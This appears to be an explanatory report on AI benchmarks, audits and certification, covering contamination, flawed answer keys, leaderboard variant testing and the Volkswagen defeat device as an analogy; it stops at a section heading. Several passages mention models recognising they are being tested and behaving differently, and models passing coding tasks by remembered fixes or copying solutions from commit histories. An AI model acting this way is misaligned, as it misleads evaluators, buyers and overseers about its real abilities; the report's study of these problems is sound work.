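# AI benchmarks and certification under regulatory and market pressure

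## What benchmarks, audits and certificates each show

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. A team with a new model runs it on the same tasks as everyone else and publishes the score. Benchmarks began as a research tool, and it did little harm there that developers tested their own systems and reported the results. AI systems now sort job applicants and write software for banks, and companies use benchmark scores to sell them. Legislators in Europe and the United States have started to write testing into law, and buyers and insurers want evidence from someone other than the seller. They are turning to methods from older industries, such as audits, certificates, and bodies that check the people who issue certificates.

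People in AI often use "benchmark", "audit" and "certificate" loosely. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reviews the laws that now require audits and finds that what it means to "audit" an AI often remains vague. This matters to buyers because a company can legitimately hold a certificate while selling a product that performs badly.

### Five terms and their limits

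An evaluation is any structured test of an AI system, such as a fixed question set, a group of experts trying to break the system's safeguards, or a trial with real users. A benchmark is one kind of evaluation, and it is appealing because it is cheap and the same for everybody. Its score shows how often one system, under one set of conditions, gave answers that the scoring rule counts as right. Those conditions include the harness (the tools, prompts, memory and budget a tester gives the model), so two honest testers can get different scores from the same model.

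Getting from the score to a claim about the world is harder. Construct validity is how well a test measures the property its users say it measures. External validity is how far a result holds outside the test. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, warns that automatic scoring draws testers towards what a machine can grade, and so towards proxies for what they want to measure. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can raise a score with no gain in ability. Draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives" and recommends them mainly where time, expertise or money is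 short.

An audit examines an organisation's claims, records and practices against stated criteria. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which sets out the vocabulary that testing laboratories and certifiers share across industries, requires someone to fix the criteria before the audit begins so that the auditor knows what information to collect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates two activities that an audit may combine: verification, which confirms or refutes a specific claim, and evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or a company. An auditor with access to the files can establish that a company ran the tests it reported and kept its test data apart from its training data, but cannot establish anything the criteria leave out. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a sound conclusion about an AI system may mislead within days or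 weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it.

Certification is a formal statement by a third party that a product or organisation meets a standard. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, the statement is issued only after someone has gathered the evidence, reviewed it and decided that it suffices. When a company makes the same statement about its own product, it is called a declaration. A certificate's scope may be narrower than the buyer supposes, and according to ISO/IEC it provides no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. A certificate is also only as demanding as the standard behind it. A management-system standard, for instance, covers how an organisation runs its processes and sets no level of performance for the product, so a firm with orderly procedures can legitimately be certified even if its product is mediocre.

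Accreditation is formal recognition that an assessor (any outside body that tests, audits or certifies) is competent to carry out specific activities. The ISO/IEC definition also requires the assessor to be impartial and consistent. A laboratory's accreditation for electrical safety, for example, does not cover assessments of bias in hiring software. Accreditation is never an endorsement of an individual product.

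### Who counts as an outsider

ISO/IEC classify assessments by who has an interest in the outcome. In a first-party assessment, the organisation that makes or provides the product examines it. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the product, as a buyer or a consumer group acting for buyers does. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. A consultant who works on the organisation's behalf and under its control still counts as first-party.

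Writers on AI often classify auditors instead by whether they have a contract with the developer. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts contractors hired by the developer as second-party, because they may cater to their clients, and keeps "third-party" for bodies with no such contract. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the same distinction but calls the hired firm an "external" auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), however, reserves "third-party audit" for work that an ostensibly independent body is hired to do, usually against standards fixed in advance, and notes that investigations by journalists, academics and non-profits do not conventionally count as audits.

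A "third-party audit" in a press release may be the work of a paid firm that spent weeks in the company's files, or of a researcher with an ordinary customer account. The firm has seen more, but it has an interest in keeping the company as a client. The researcher can publish more freely but may have missed whatever the public product does not reveal. For certification, the ISO/IEC sense of "third-party" is the workable one, because a certifier normally has a contract with the company it certifies. Under that definition, a buyer still has to ask who chose the assessor, who paid, and who could have blocked the report.

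### Six roles, and what happens when they merge

Every testing regime needs someone to write the standard, build the product, test it, check the tester, enforce the result and rely on it. In American company accounting, these roles are almost fully separate. One board writes the accounting rules, the company prepares its accounts, an audit firm examines them, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the audit firm, the securities regulator pursues false accounts, and investors rely on the audited accounts. AI has no settled equivalent of the body that inspects the auditors, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to create one on the accounting model.

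When a company tests its own tool, mistakes can go undetected even if no one is dishonest. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, audited companies that make AI recruitment tools. *AI in recruitment*, a summary of the results by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes one company that may have trained and tested its tool on the same data, so that problems with accuracy and bias went undetected. A tool can do well on data it has already seen and still do poorly on new data. The companies also set their own standards. They had no common measure of accuracy or common threshold, and at least one accepted accuracy that was "at least better than random". The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) rejects that as proof of fair treatment.

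Commercial pressure can make a developer's own safety tests less reliable. A developer racing to release a product may press its safety staff to narrow their tests or approve the product early, according to Brundage and colleagues. Having someone outside the company control the test questions removes part of this problem. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data developers cannot see beforehand, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports.

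An assessor can also have a conflict of interest. ISO and IEC allow the owner of a certification scheme to assess under it, and such an owner could win customers by easing its own rules. An audit firm that sells advice to the company it audits has a similar conflict, because it may end up judging its own advice. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) lists possible safeguards, including a ban on selling other services to audit clients and government selection of the auditor.

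New York City's bias-audit law is an example of weak enforcement. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, restricts the use of automated hiring tools that have not been audited for bias. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies themselves largely decide whether theirs do. In the first six months, employers and vendors published only nineteen audits. Outsiders can't tell how many of the companies that published nothing were exempt and how many were ignoring the law, and the city department that enforces it did not find out either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged the department's work "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports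 that the department had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the Comptroller's team found at least 17.

### One hiring tool, four kinds of evidence

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview, and a hospital group is considering buying it to recruit nurses. The example and its figures are invented, but the studies are real.

The seller begins with a benchmark score of 96% accuracy on 1,000 public résumés, of which 100 belong to well-qualified nurses. The score is less impressive than it sounds, because a tool that rejected everyone would score 90%. The seller's tool recommended 80 people, 72 of them well qualified. Its precision, the share of its recommendations that were right, is 90%, and its recall, the share of good candidates it found, is 72%. At a looser setting, the tool recommends 180 people and finds 95 of the 100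 good nurses. Precision drops to 53% and accuracy to 91%, but a hospital short of nurses would much prefer this setting. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses the same choice between precision and recall in hiring to show why testers should decide the purpose of testing before they choose a test.

The benchmark *FAIRE* (2025) tests for racial and gender bias by having language models score résumés against a job description or rank them in batches of five. Its résumés come from public collections, so a model may have been trained on some of them. The hospital also can't tell from two percentages alone whether the tool is really better than a rival that scored 94%. In February 2026, statisticians at NIST proposed a more precise way to estimate the uncertainty in such scores, working with 22 language models and three common benchmarks. So far, the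 hospital knows little more than the score the seller reports for the tool on one set of résumés.

It now asks an independent laboratory for an evaluation. The laboratory could write new test cases with known answers, using the method that Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They collected 186 job descriptions and had language models write a résumé for each that met exactly the stated requirements. They then removed some required qualifications to create a worse candidate, or added some preferred ones to create a better candidate. A sound screener should pick the better of two unequal résumés and decline to choose between two with the same qualifications that differ only in signals of race or gender. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, picked correctly in 96% of the unequal pairs, but many of the nine models tested did worse, and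 the models did not reliably abstain when the candidates were equal.

The two halves of that test catch different faults. A tool that picked interviewees by lottery would show no racial preference over time, but it would be useless to the hospital. Castleman and colleagues criticise most earlier studies for testing only fairness between groups and not whether the tool could recognise the stronger candidate. They also say that a high score on their own test is necessary but not sufficient. That seems right, because a real applicant seldom has all of another's qualifications and more.

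An evaluation's results also apply only to the version of the product that was tested. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen language models on 24,024 pairs of applicants each. The applicants in a pair were identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, advanced applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, favoured those with Black-sounding names by 3.01 points, and GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap. A hospital's evaluation shows how one version of a tool, at particular settings, treated test applicants, and if the seller later swaps the model inside the tool, any bias may change in size or even direction.

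An audit can examine how a company checks its own tools, as the ICO's audits of providers of AI recruitment tools did between August 2023 and May 2024. The auditors read policies and design documents and interviewed technical and privacy staff. They found tools that let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics, and companies that guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity, sometimes from a name alone. The ICO considered such guesses too inaccurate for monitoring bias, so a company relying on them could report in good faith that it had found no bias and be wrong. A benchmark score is unlikely to have exposed this fault, because it lay in the company's method of checking. The ICO made 296 recommendations, and the companies rejected none.

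In the hospital's case, an auditor might find that the seller updates its model every month but repeats its bias test once a year. The hospital then knows the seller's practices as of the audit date, in as much depth as the auditor examined them. Brundage and colleagues propose graded assurance levels to show how deep an audit went. The hospital may still not know whether the seller passed. The ICO issued recommendations, whereas *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* argues that an effective external audit needs a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, that others can act on.

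A certificate records that someone other than the seller has compared the evidence with a named standard, decided that it suffices, and put their name to the decision. If the scheme includes surveillance, the certifier also repeats its checks and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. Under a management-system standard, the certificate shows the hospital that the seller has a procedure for finding and fixing bias, while under a product standard with a pass mark, it shows that a particular version reached the mark. Neither kind shows how many good nurses the tool turned away, so the hospital should also ask for the test report.

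### What a law and a buyer can each do

A law can require a test or reward one. New York City requires one for automated hiring tools. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* lists an audit within the past year, public information about it, and notices to candidates as conditions of using a tool. The audit reports impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold used as a warning sign in American federal guidelines. The city's listed conditions do not include a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor figure and still meet them. European law also rewards companies that follow an officially recognised standard by presuming that they have met the legal duties it covers, though for some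 products they must also satisfy a notified body, an assessor authorised by a member state. American legislators have taken up a related idea, the independent verification organization, which is an assessor licensed or designated by a government. Courts add a looser incentive. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a maker of hiring software, must face class-action claims of discrimination. A company in that position would want good test records even if no statute required them.

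A buyer can require a test by contract without any statute, choose the test itself, and refuse a product that hasn't been tested. Alongside its audit findings, the ICO (2024) published questions to help organisations buying recruitment tools get clear assurances from sellers. Buyers can also be more exacting than a general rule. The method of Castleman and colleagues works on an employer's own job advertisements, so the hospital could demand results for the nursing posts it fills. A large hospital group can insist on seeing a seller's records, but a single clinic lacks the leverage to get them and the staff to read them, and would gain most from an audit that many buyers share. The hospital's interests also differ from the applicants'. It wants good nurses and no lawsuits, so it may have no reason to investigate if the tool wrongly rejects a few hundred people who never find out.

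## Why benchmarks lose their value and how they are revised

A benchmark score is usually the first evidence a buyer gets, and it can mislead even when the seller reports it honestly. The test may measure the wrong thing from the start, or its answer key may contain mistakes. With use, questions leak into training data, developers tune their models to the test, and the best systems all score near the top. Benchmark makers can fix some of these problems. In 2026, the makers and users of several leading benchmarks had to correct them or stop using them.

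### How far a score can drift from ability

A model that solves 400 of a benchmark's 500 tasks scores 80%. Those tasks are a sample of all the tasks the benchmark's makers might have written, and another sample would have produced a slightly different score. The standard error, the typical size of that difference, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a score p on n tasks. In this case it is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval is about twice that on either side, or ±3.5 points, so the score is consistent with a true ability anywhere from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. A second model that scores 82% may therefore be no better. Comparing the two models task by task is more precise, because both attempt the same hard tasks, but it requires their results on every task, not just their overall scores.

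Using four times as many tasks halves this error, but a longer test does not reduce the effect of contamination. Suppose a tenth of the tasks leaked into the training data, and a model solves all of those and 75% of the rest. Its score is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 75, or 77.5%. The extra 2.5 points are within the ±3.5 margin of error, so nobody could detect the leak from the score alone. Weaker models gain more from the same leak, which raises the score of a model with a true ability of 40% to 46%, but that of a model with a true ability of 95% only to 95.5%. Contamination therefore makes a poor product look closer to a good one.

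Selective reporting inflates scores even when no question has leaked. A developer might test ten variants of a model, each with a true ability of 80%, on 500 tasks and publish only the best result. If the ten errors are independent, the highest is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, which adds about 2.8 points. The gain is usually smaller in practice because variants of one model tend to fail the same tasks, though a developer can also test fifty variants instead of ten. Leaks and selective reporting add up, so the model with a true ability of 75% and a tenth of the tasks leaked would score about 80% if published as the best of ten.

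### Tests that measure the wrong thing

All of that assumes the tasks measure the right ability. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how well benchmark makers support that assumption. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of the irrelevant ones. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining 522, kept 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

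Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so most readers could not make even the first calculation above. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did. Most articles (78.2%) defined the property they were testing, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The exact percentages are uncertain because two reviewers who coded the same 46 articles agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

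A choice that looks reasonable can spoil a test. For example, the reviewers note that some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's score does not predict how well it will handle large, awkward ones. More than a quarter of the benchmarks they reviewed relied at least partly on data that was easy to get. Tests can also leave out important subjects. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) found no question about evading human oversight among 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks.

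Researchers can also check validity by comparing scores across benchmarks. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the other (convergent validity), and scores on either should be much less closely related to scores on a spelling test (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

An earlier review, *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), assessed how well 24 benchmarks were made. It rated each from 0 to 15 on 46 criteria drawn from the literature and from interviews with more than twenty policymakers, developers and researchers. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that all the big developers reported at the time, came last with an average of 5.5. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, got 11.0. Developers published results on both benchmarks side by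 side without mentioning the difference in quality. Fourteen of the 24 benchmarks had neither repeated runs nor any measure of uncertainty, and 17 had no easy-to-use script for reproducing the original results.

The best models have since saturated both exams, so these ratings are now mostly of historical interest. The rating method's designers also acknowledged that it gave every criterion the same weight and left out construct validity, because judging that would take experts in each field. A well-documented benchmark could therefore rate highly even if it measured the wrong thing.

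### Faulty answer keys and remembered answers

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, shows how faults that look separate can make each other worse. Each task gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code from before the fix. The model's change must pass hidden tests taken from the project's own fix. In 2024 OpenAI had 1,699 of the tasks each reviewed by three software engineers, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this subset became a standard figure in model launches.

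Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. It took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers examine each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report does not mention, so a working repair without a function of that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the task description.

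Those faults affect 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, so a score of 80.9% may already be close to the highest achievable. The 59.4% fault rate cannot be extrapolated to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI chose which tasks to audit based on o3 having struggled with them.

OpenAI also tested for contamination by using GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original fix or exact task details for at least some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its identification number. Such probing shows that a model was trained on the material but doesn't measure how many points it gained as a result.

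The strongest sign that models gain points by remembering repairs comes from the faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task never clearly asked for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced it. Even a skilled programmer would probably fail such a task without having seen the repair, but a model that remembered it would pass. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in half a year. OpenAI is not a neutral judge, since it competes on this benchmark, but the tasks are public and anyone can check its examples. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of leading models, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

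OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, made by the data company Scale AI. Less than five months later, on 8 July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports. The top score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that followed. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 broken tasks (34.1%). Nobody examined the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true number could be higher.

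Some tests in SWE-bench Pro are too strict and reject good work, while others are too weak and accept incomplete repairs. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, had already dropped the benchmark for another reason. According to The Decoder, some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past code changes. That is a fault in the test harness, which left the answers accessible to the models.

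### Private trials at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no answer key. Visitors type a question, read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the votes into ratings, on a scale where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. New questions arrive every day, so memorising them is largely pointless, but selective reporting is still possible.

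*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some companies had tested many private variants and made public only the one they preferred. It counted 27 private variants from Meta alone in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. To measure the effect of chance, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

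LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* attributes the gap between the identical copies to ordinary noise, since their confidence intervals overlapped. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only its best result benefits from this noise. The size of that benefit is what matters, and the two sides' estimates are far apart. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation but report conflicting figures for it, about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much spread the simulation assumes. Its own estimate was 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a note setting out the technical objections, puts the effect at a tenth of the claimed size.

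The identical copies' intervals of about ±21 points imply a standard error of about 11, so the best of ten such copies would gain roughly 16 points by luck. The benefit from luck alone is therefore probably much closer to LMArena's figure than to the 100 points, and later votes gradually remove it.

Tuning a model to please voters has a more lasting effect. LMArena considers it a service to help developers find the variant people like best, but this becomes a problem when buyers get a different one. In April 2025, the Llama 4 model that Meta had entered turned out to be a special version optimised for human preference, and LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%,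 with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, which is a good reason not to apply the figure to the live leaderboard. Still, a large gain on one test with little gain elsewhere is what one would expect from a model fitted to that test.

Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and Arena sells detailed evaluations to the companies it ranks. The Next Web (2026) reported that this service was bringing in $30 million a year by December 2025 and that this figure had more than tripled by June 2026.

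Arena has tightened its rules. LMArena promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in after release. Arena's April policy (2026) also requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they tested is the one they will release, and Arena removes the score if the two differ. Singh and colleagues had gone further, asking for a cap on private variants, for example three at a time, and permanent publication of every score. Arena's two rules reduce the effect of luck on scores and catch switched models, but a developer can still hide its lower-scoring variants.

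### Who pays for a benchmark and who sees it

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of unpublished mathematics problems that each take a specialist hours or days to solve. The answers were not on the web, so there was little to leak into training data. Models at the time solved less than 2% of the problems. The following month, OpenAI demonstrated o3 and reported a score just above 25%. The public learned the same day that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reports that an Epoch contractor then complained that mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the funding, and that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.

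According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all the questions and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still completing. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's permission to name its sponsor publicly or show the problems to anyone else. It could tell the mathematicians that an unnamed AI company was paying, and admitted that it should have done so systematically. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

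None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, but a developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on it. If a team repeatedly checks its work against the same problems and keeps whatever raises the score, the model gradually fits those problems. Bean and colleagues count this as a form of contamination and note that it happens even when developers act in good faith. OpenAI's competitors could not check their own work against these problems in this way.

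The 50 problems with hidden solutions were meant as a safeguard, since a model that had memorised the others should do worse on these. But 50 problems are too few to detect anything but a large difference. For a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, the standard error is 6.1 points on the 50 and 2.7 on the other 250, so the two scores would have to differ by more than about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

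Epoch had reasons to accept OpenAI's money. Problems at this level are expensive to write, and it had approached several possible funders before reaching the agreement. Epoch has since disclosed the relationship in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which states that OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to part of it. Readers can use this disclosure to discount a score, but they can't determine from it how large the discount should be.

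### Secret questions and public ones

FrontierMath also shows that keeping a benchmark's questions secret can delay the correction of errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The count rose after human checks, and in June, nineteen months after the launch, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in all. Outsiders could do little to speed this up because almost none of them were allowed to see the questions. By contrast, anyone could inspect SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, and OpenAI exposed their faults without needing the maker's permission.

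The corrections raised FrontierMath scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements. The errors had therefore badly misled people who read the scores as a level of ability, but not people who used them to choose between models. This matters for certification because a product passes or fails on its score, not its rank.

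Secret questions do not prevent every kind of gaming. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines evaluators that hide some or all of their testing process. It counts Chatbot Arena among them and warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular there. A developer can learn a test's style without seeing its questions. Secrecy also does not help against a model that recognises it is being tested and behaves differently.

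Most makers who want both protection and scrutiny combine public and private problems. Epoch has published 12 FrontierMath problems so that outsiders can judge their style and inspect complete test runs, and keeps the rest private. Other makers add a canary string, a distinctive sequence of characters that lets developers filter a benchmark out of their training data. Reuel and colleagues point out that nobody can force developers to use it. Testers can also check for contamination by writing new questions that closely resemble the old ones and comparing the results. On GSM8K, a long-saturated set of school mathematics problems, models did markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, which Bean and colleagues read as a likely sign of contamination.

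A fourth approach uses public problems that nobody has yet solved, so there are no solutions to leak. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems with a budget of $300 per problem. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, solved two problems, or 3%.

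Even this protection weakens over time. By late October 2026, Epoch AI had recorded solutions to 17 of the 68 problems, including those found without AI. None of the models it had tested by then had training data recent enough to include these solutions, but later models may. The method also works only where a machine can verify an answer nobody has seen before, and an employer has no such way to check whether a hiring tool finds good nurses.

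### Versions, retirement and replacement

Once a maker corrects a benchmark, its old and new scores are no longer comparable. Reuel and colleagues recommend releasing a new task version for small repairs, such as removing a faulty question, and a new version of the whole benchmark for larger changes. Over a few months, the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists repaired problems, software updates, a higher token limit (the amount of text a model may process) and a rule that lets a run count even if 2% of the questions fail to run. To restore comparisons after the large correction in June 2026, Epoch published new scores for a selection of older models.

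Evaluators should keep the same records for the harness, the software that runs the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports a major upgrade to its harness in February 2026 and the use of only 484 of the 500 tasks. Epoch's scores from January are therefore hard to compare with those from March, or with a developer's own score on the full set. The records should also include limits like those on FrontierMath, where Epoch lets a model run Python code and process up to a million tokens per problem, but forces it to answer once it reaches 660,000.

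Repairing a benchmark does not prevent saturation. Digital Applied (2026), a digital consultancy, reported in June that Claude Fable 5 had reached about 88% on the corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, roughly ten points ahead of the next model. That tier has 41 private problems, so the lead amounts to about four problems, and the standard error on the top score alone is about five points. Within nineteen months, a benchmark that every model had failed was too easy and too short to rank the best ones reliably.

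The maker can then retire the benchmark, and Reuel and colleagues want every official page to carry a clear notice when that happens. Without one, sellers can keep quoting a score that no longer distinguishes their product from others. Replacing a benchmark takes longer and costs more than retiring it, particularly if the new tasks are to avoid the old ones' faults. After its two audits, OpenAI called for coding benchmarks with tasks written specially by experienced programmers instead of taken from old software projects. It also pointed to GDPval, its own test of professional work, for which specialists write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. This approach makes leaks less likely and grading less mechanical, but it costs far more than running a script, and outsiders have to trust the reviewers.

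A buyer who writes a benchmark score into a three-year contract should expect the benchmark to lose its value before the contract ends. The contract can at least specify the benchmark's version, the harness and the test date, require a result for each task, and state who will choose a replacement benchmark.

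## How products are built to pass tests, in cars and in AI

Regulators and crash testers publish their procedures so that every car maker faces the same conditions. Makers can also learn from these procedures what the tests leave out. Volkswagen exploited this knowledge with software that ran the pollution controls fully only during official tests. Other makers broke no rule, but strengthened mainly the side of the car that testers crashed. AI developers can tailor a product to a known test in the same way, and some of their models can also detect when they are being tested.

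### Volkswagen's two modes

American regulators measure exhaust on a chassis dynamometer, a fixture that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. The car follows a fixed speed profile that takes about 31 minutes and covers 11 miles. Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* that the profile is public so that an independent party can run the test fairly.

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for new American limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm health. According to Volkswagen's *The Emissions Issue*, the strictest limit was 31 milligrams per kilometre, about a sixth of what Europe then allowed. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine lowers NOx but produces more soot, which clogs the particulate filter. Contag and colleagues cite a New York State complaint that put the filter's life in normal use at 50,000 miles, when the rules required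 120,000. The engineers realised they could not meet the limit with a car that enough Americans would buy, and decided to cheat, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

Contag and colleagues worked out how the software operated from the engine computer's code and documents by its supplier, Bosch. If the coolant, fuel, oil and air pressure were within set ranges when the engine started, as they usually are, the computer selected the clean mode. It then compared the distance covered with the time elapsed. Later versions held seven pairs of curves, each giving the shortest and longest distance a car could have covered at any moment of a test. Once the car was outside the limits of all seven pairs, it could not be on a known test, so the computer switched to the dirtier mode. A commuter who drove like the test therefore got clean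 exhaust for longer, but a regulator running a standard test never saw the dirtier mode.

The same researchers searched 926 versions of the software, spanning eight years, and found a potential defeat device (the legal term for such a mechanism) in 406. They also describe what they consider a defeat device in the Fiat 500X, which cleaned its NOx trap less often from 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started. The European laboratory test lasted about 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had stated that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a test, but a timer can delay the change until after the test without detecting that one is under way.

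### Three cars on Californian roads

An inexpensive study exposed the gap. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, awarded West Virginia University about $69,000 to test three diesel cars on the road: a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 (West Virginia University, 2019). The engineers drove each car with portable measuring equipment on board over five routes that covered motorways, city streets and hills.

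*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that on the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. On a dynamometer in California's laboratory, the same cars had emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometre, about half and a little over a third of the limit. The road tests began with warm engines, when emissions should be lower than after a cold start.

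A high reading on the road did not prove cheating. The BMW met the limit on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold in the hills, and the Passat met it while cruising on flat motorway. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars. They had found a discrepancy whose cause regulators still had to determine.

That took more than 18 months, because Volkswagen employees gave the regulators data and explanations that pointed to innocent technical faults. In 2014 the company refined the software to recognise a test from the angle of the steering wheel, and told customers that the update improved durability. Volkswagen disclosed the device on 3 September 2015. About 590,000 cars in the United States had one, and the U.S. Department of Justice put their emissions at up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen counted around eleven million affected vehicles worldwide. In January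 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion, on top of earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion.

### Europe adds a road test

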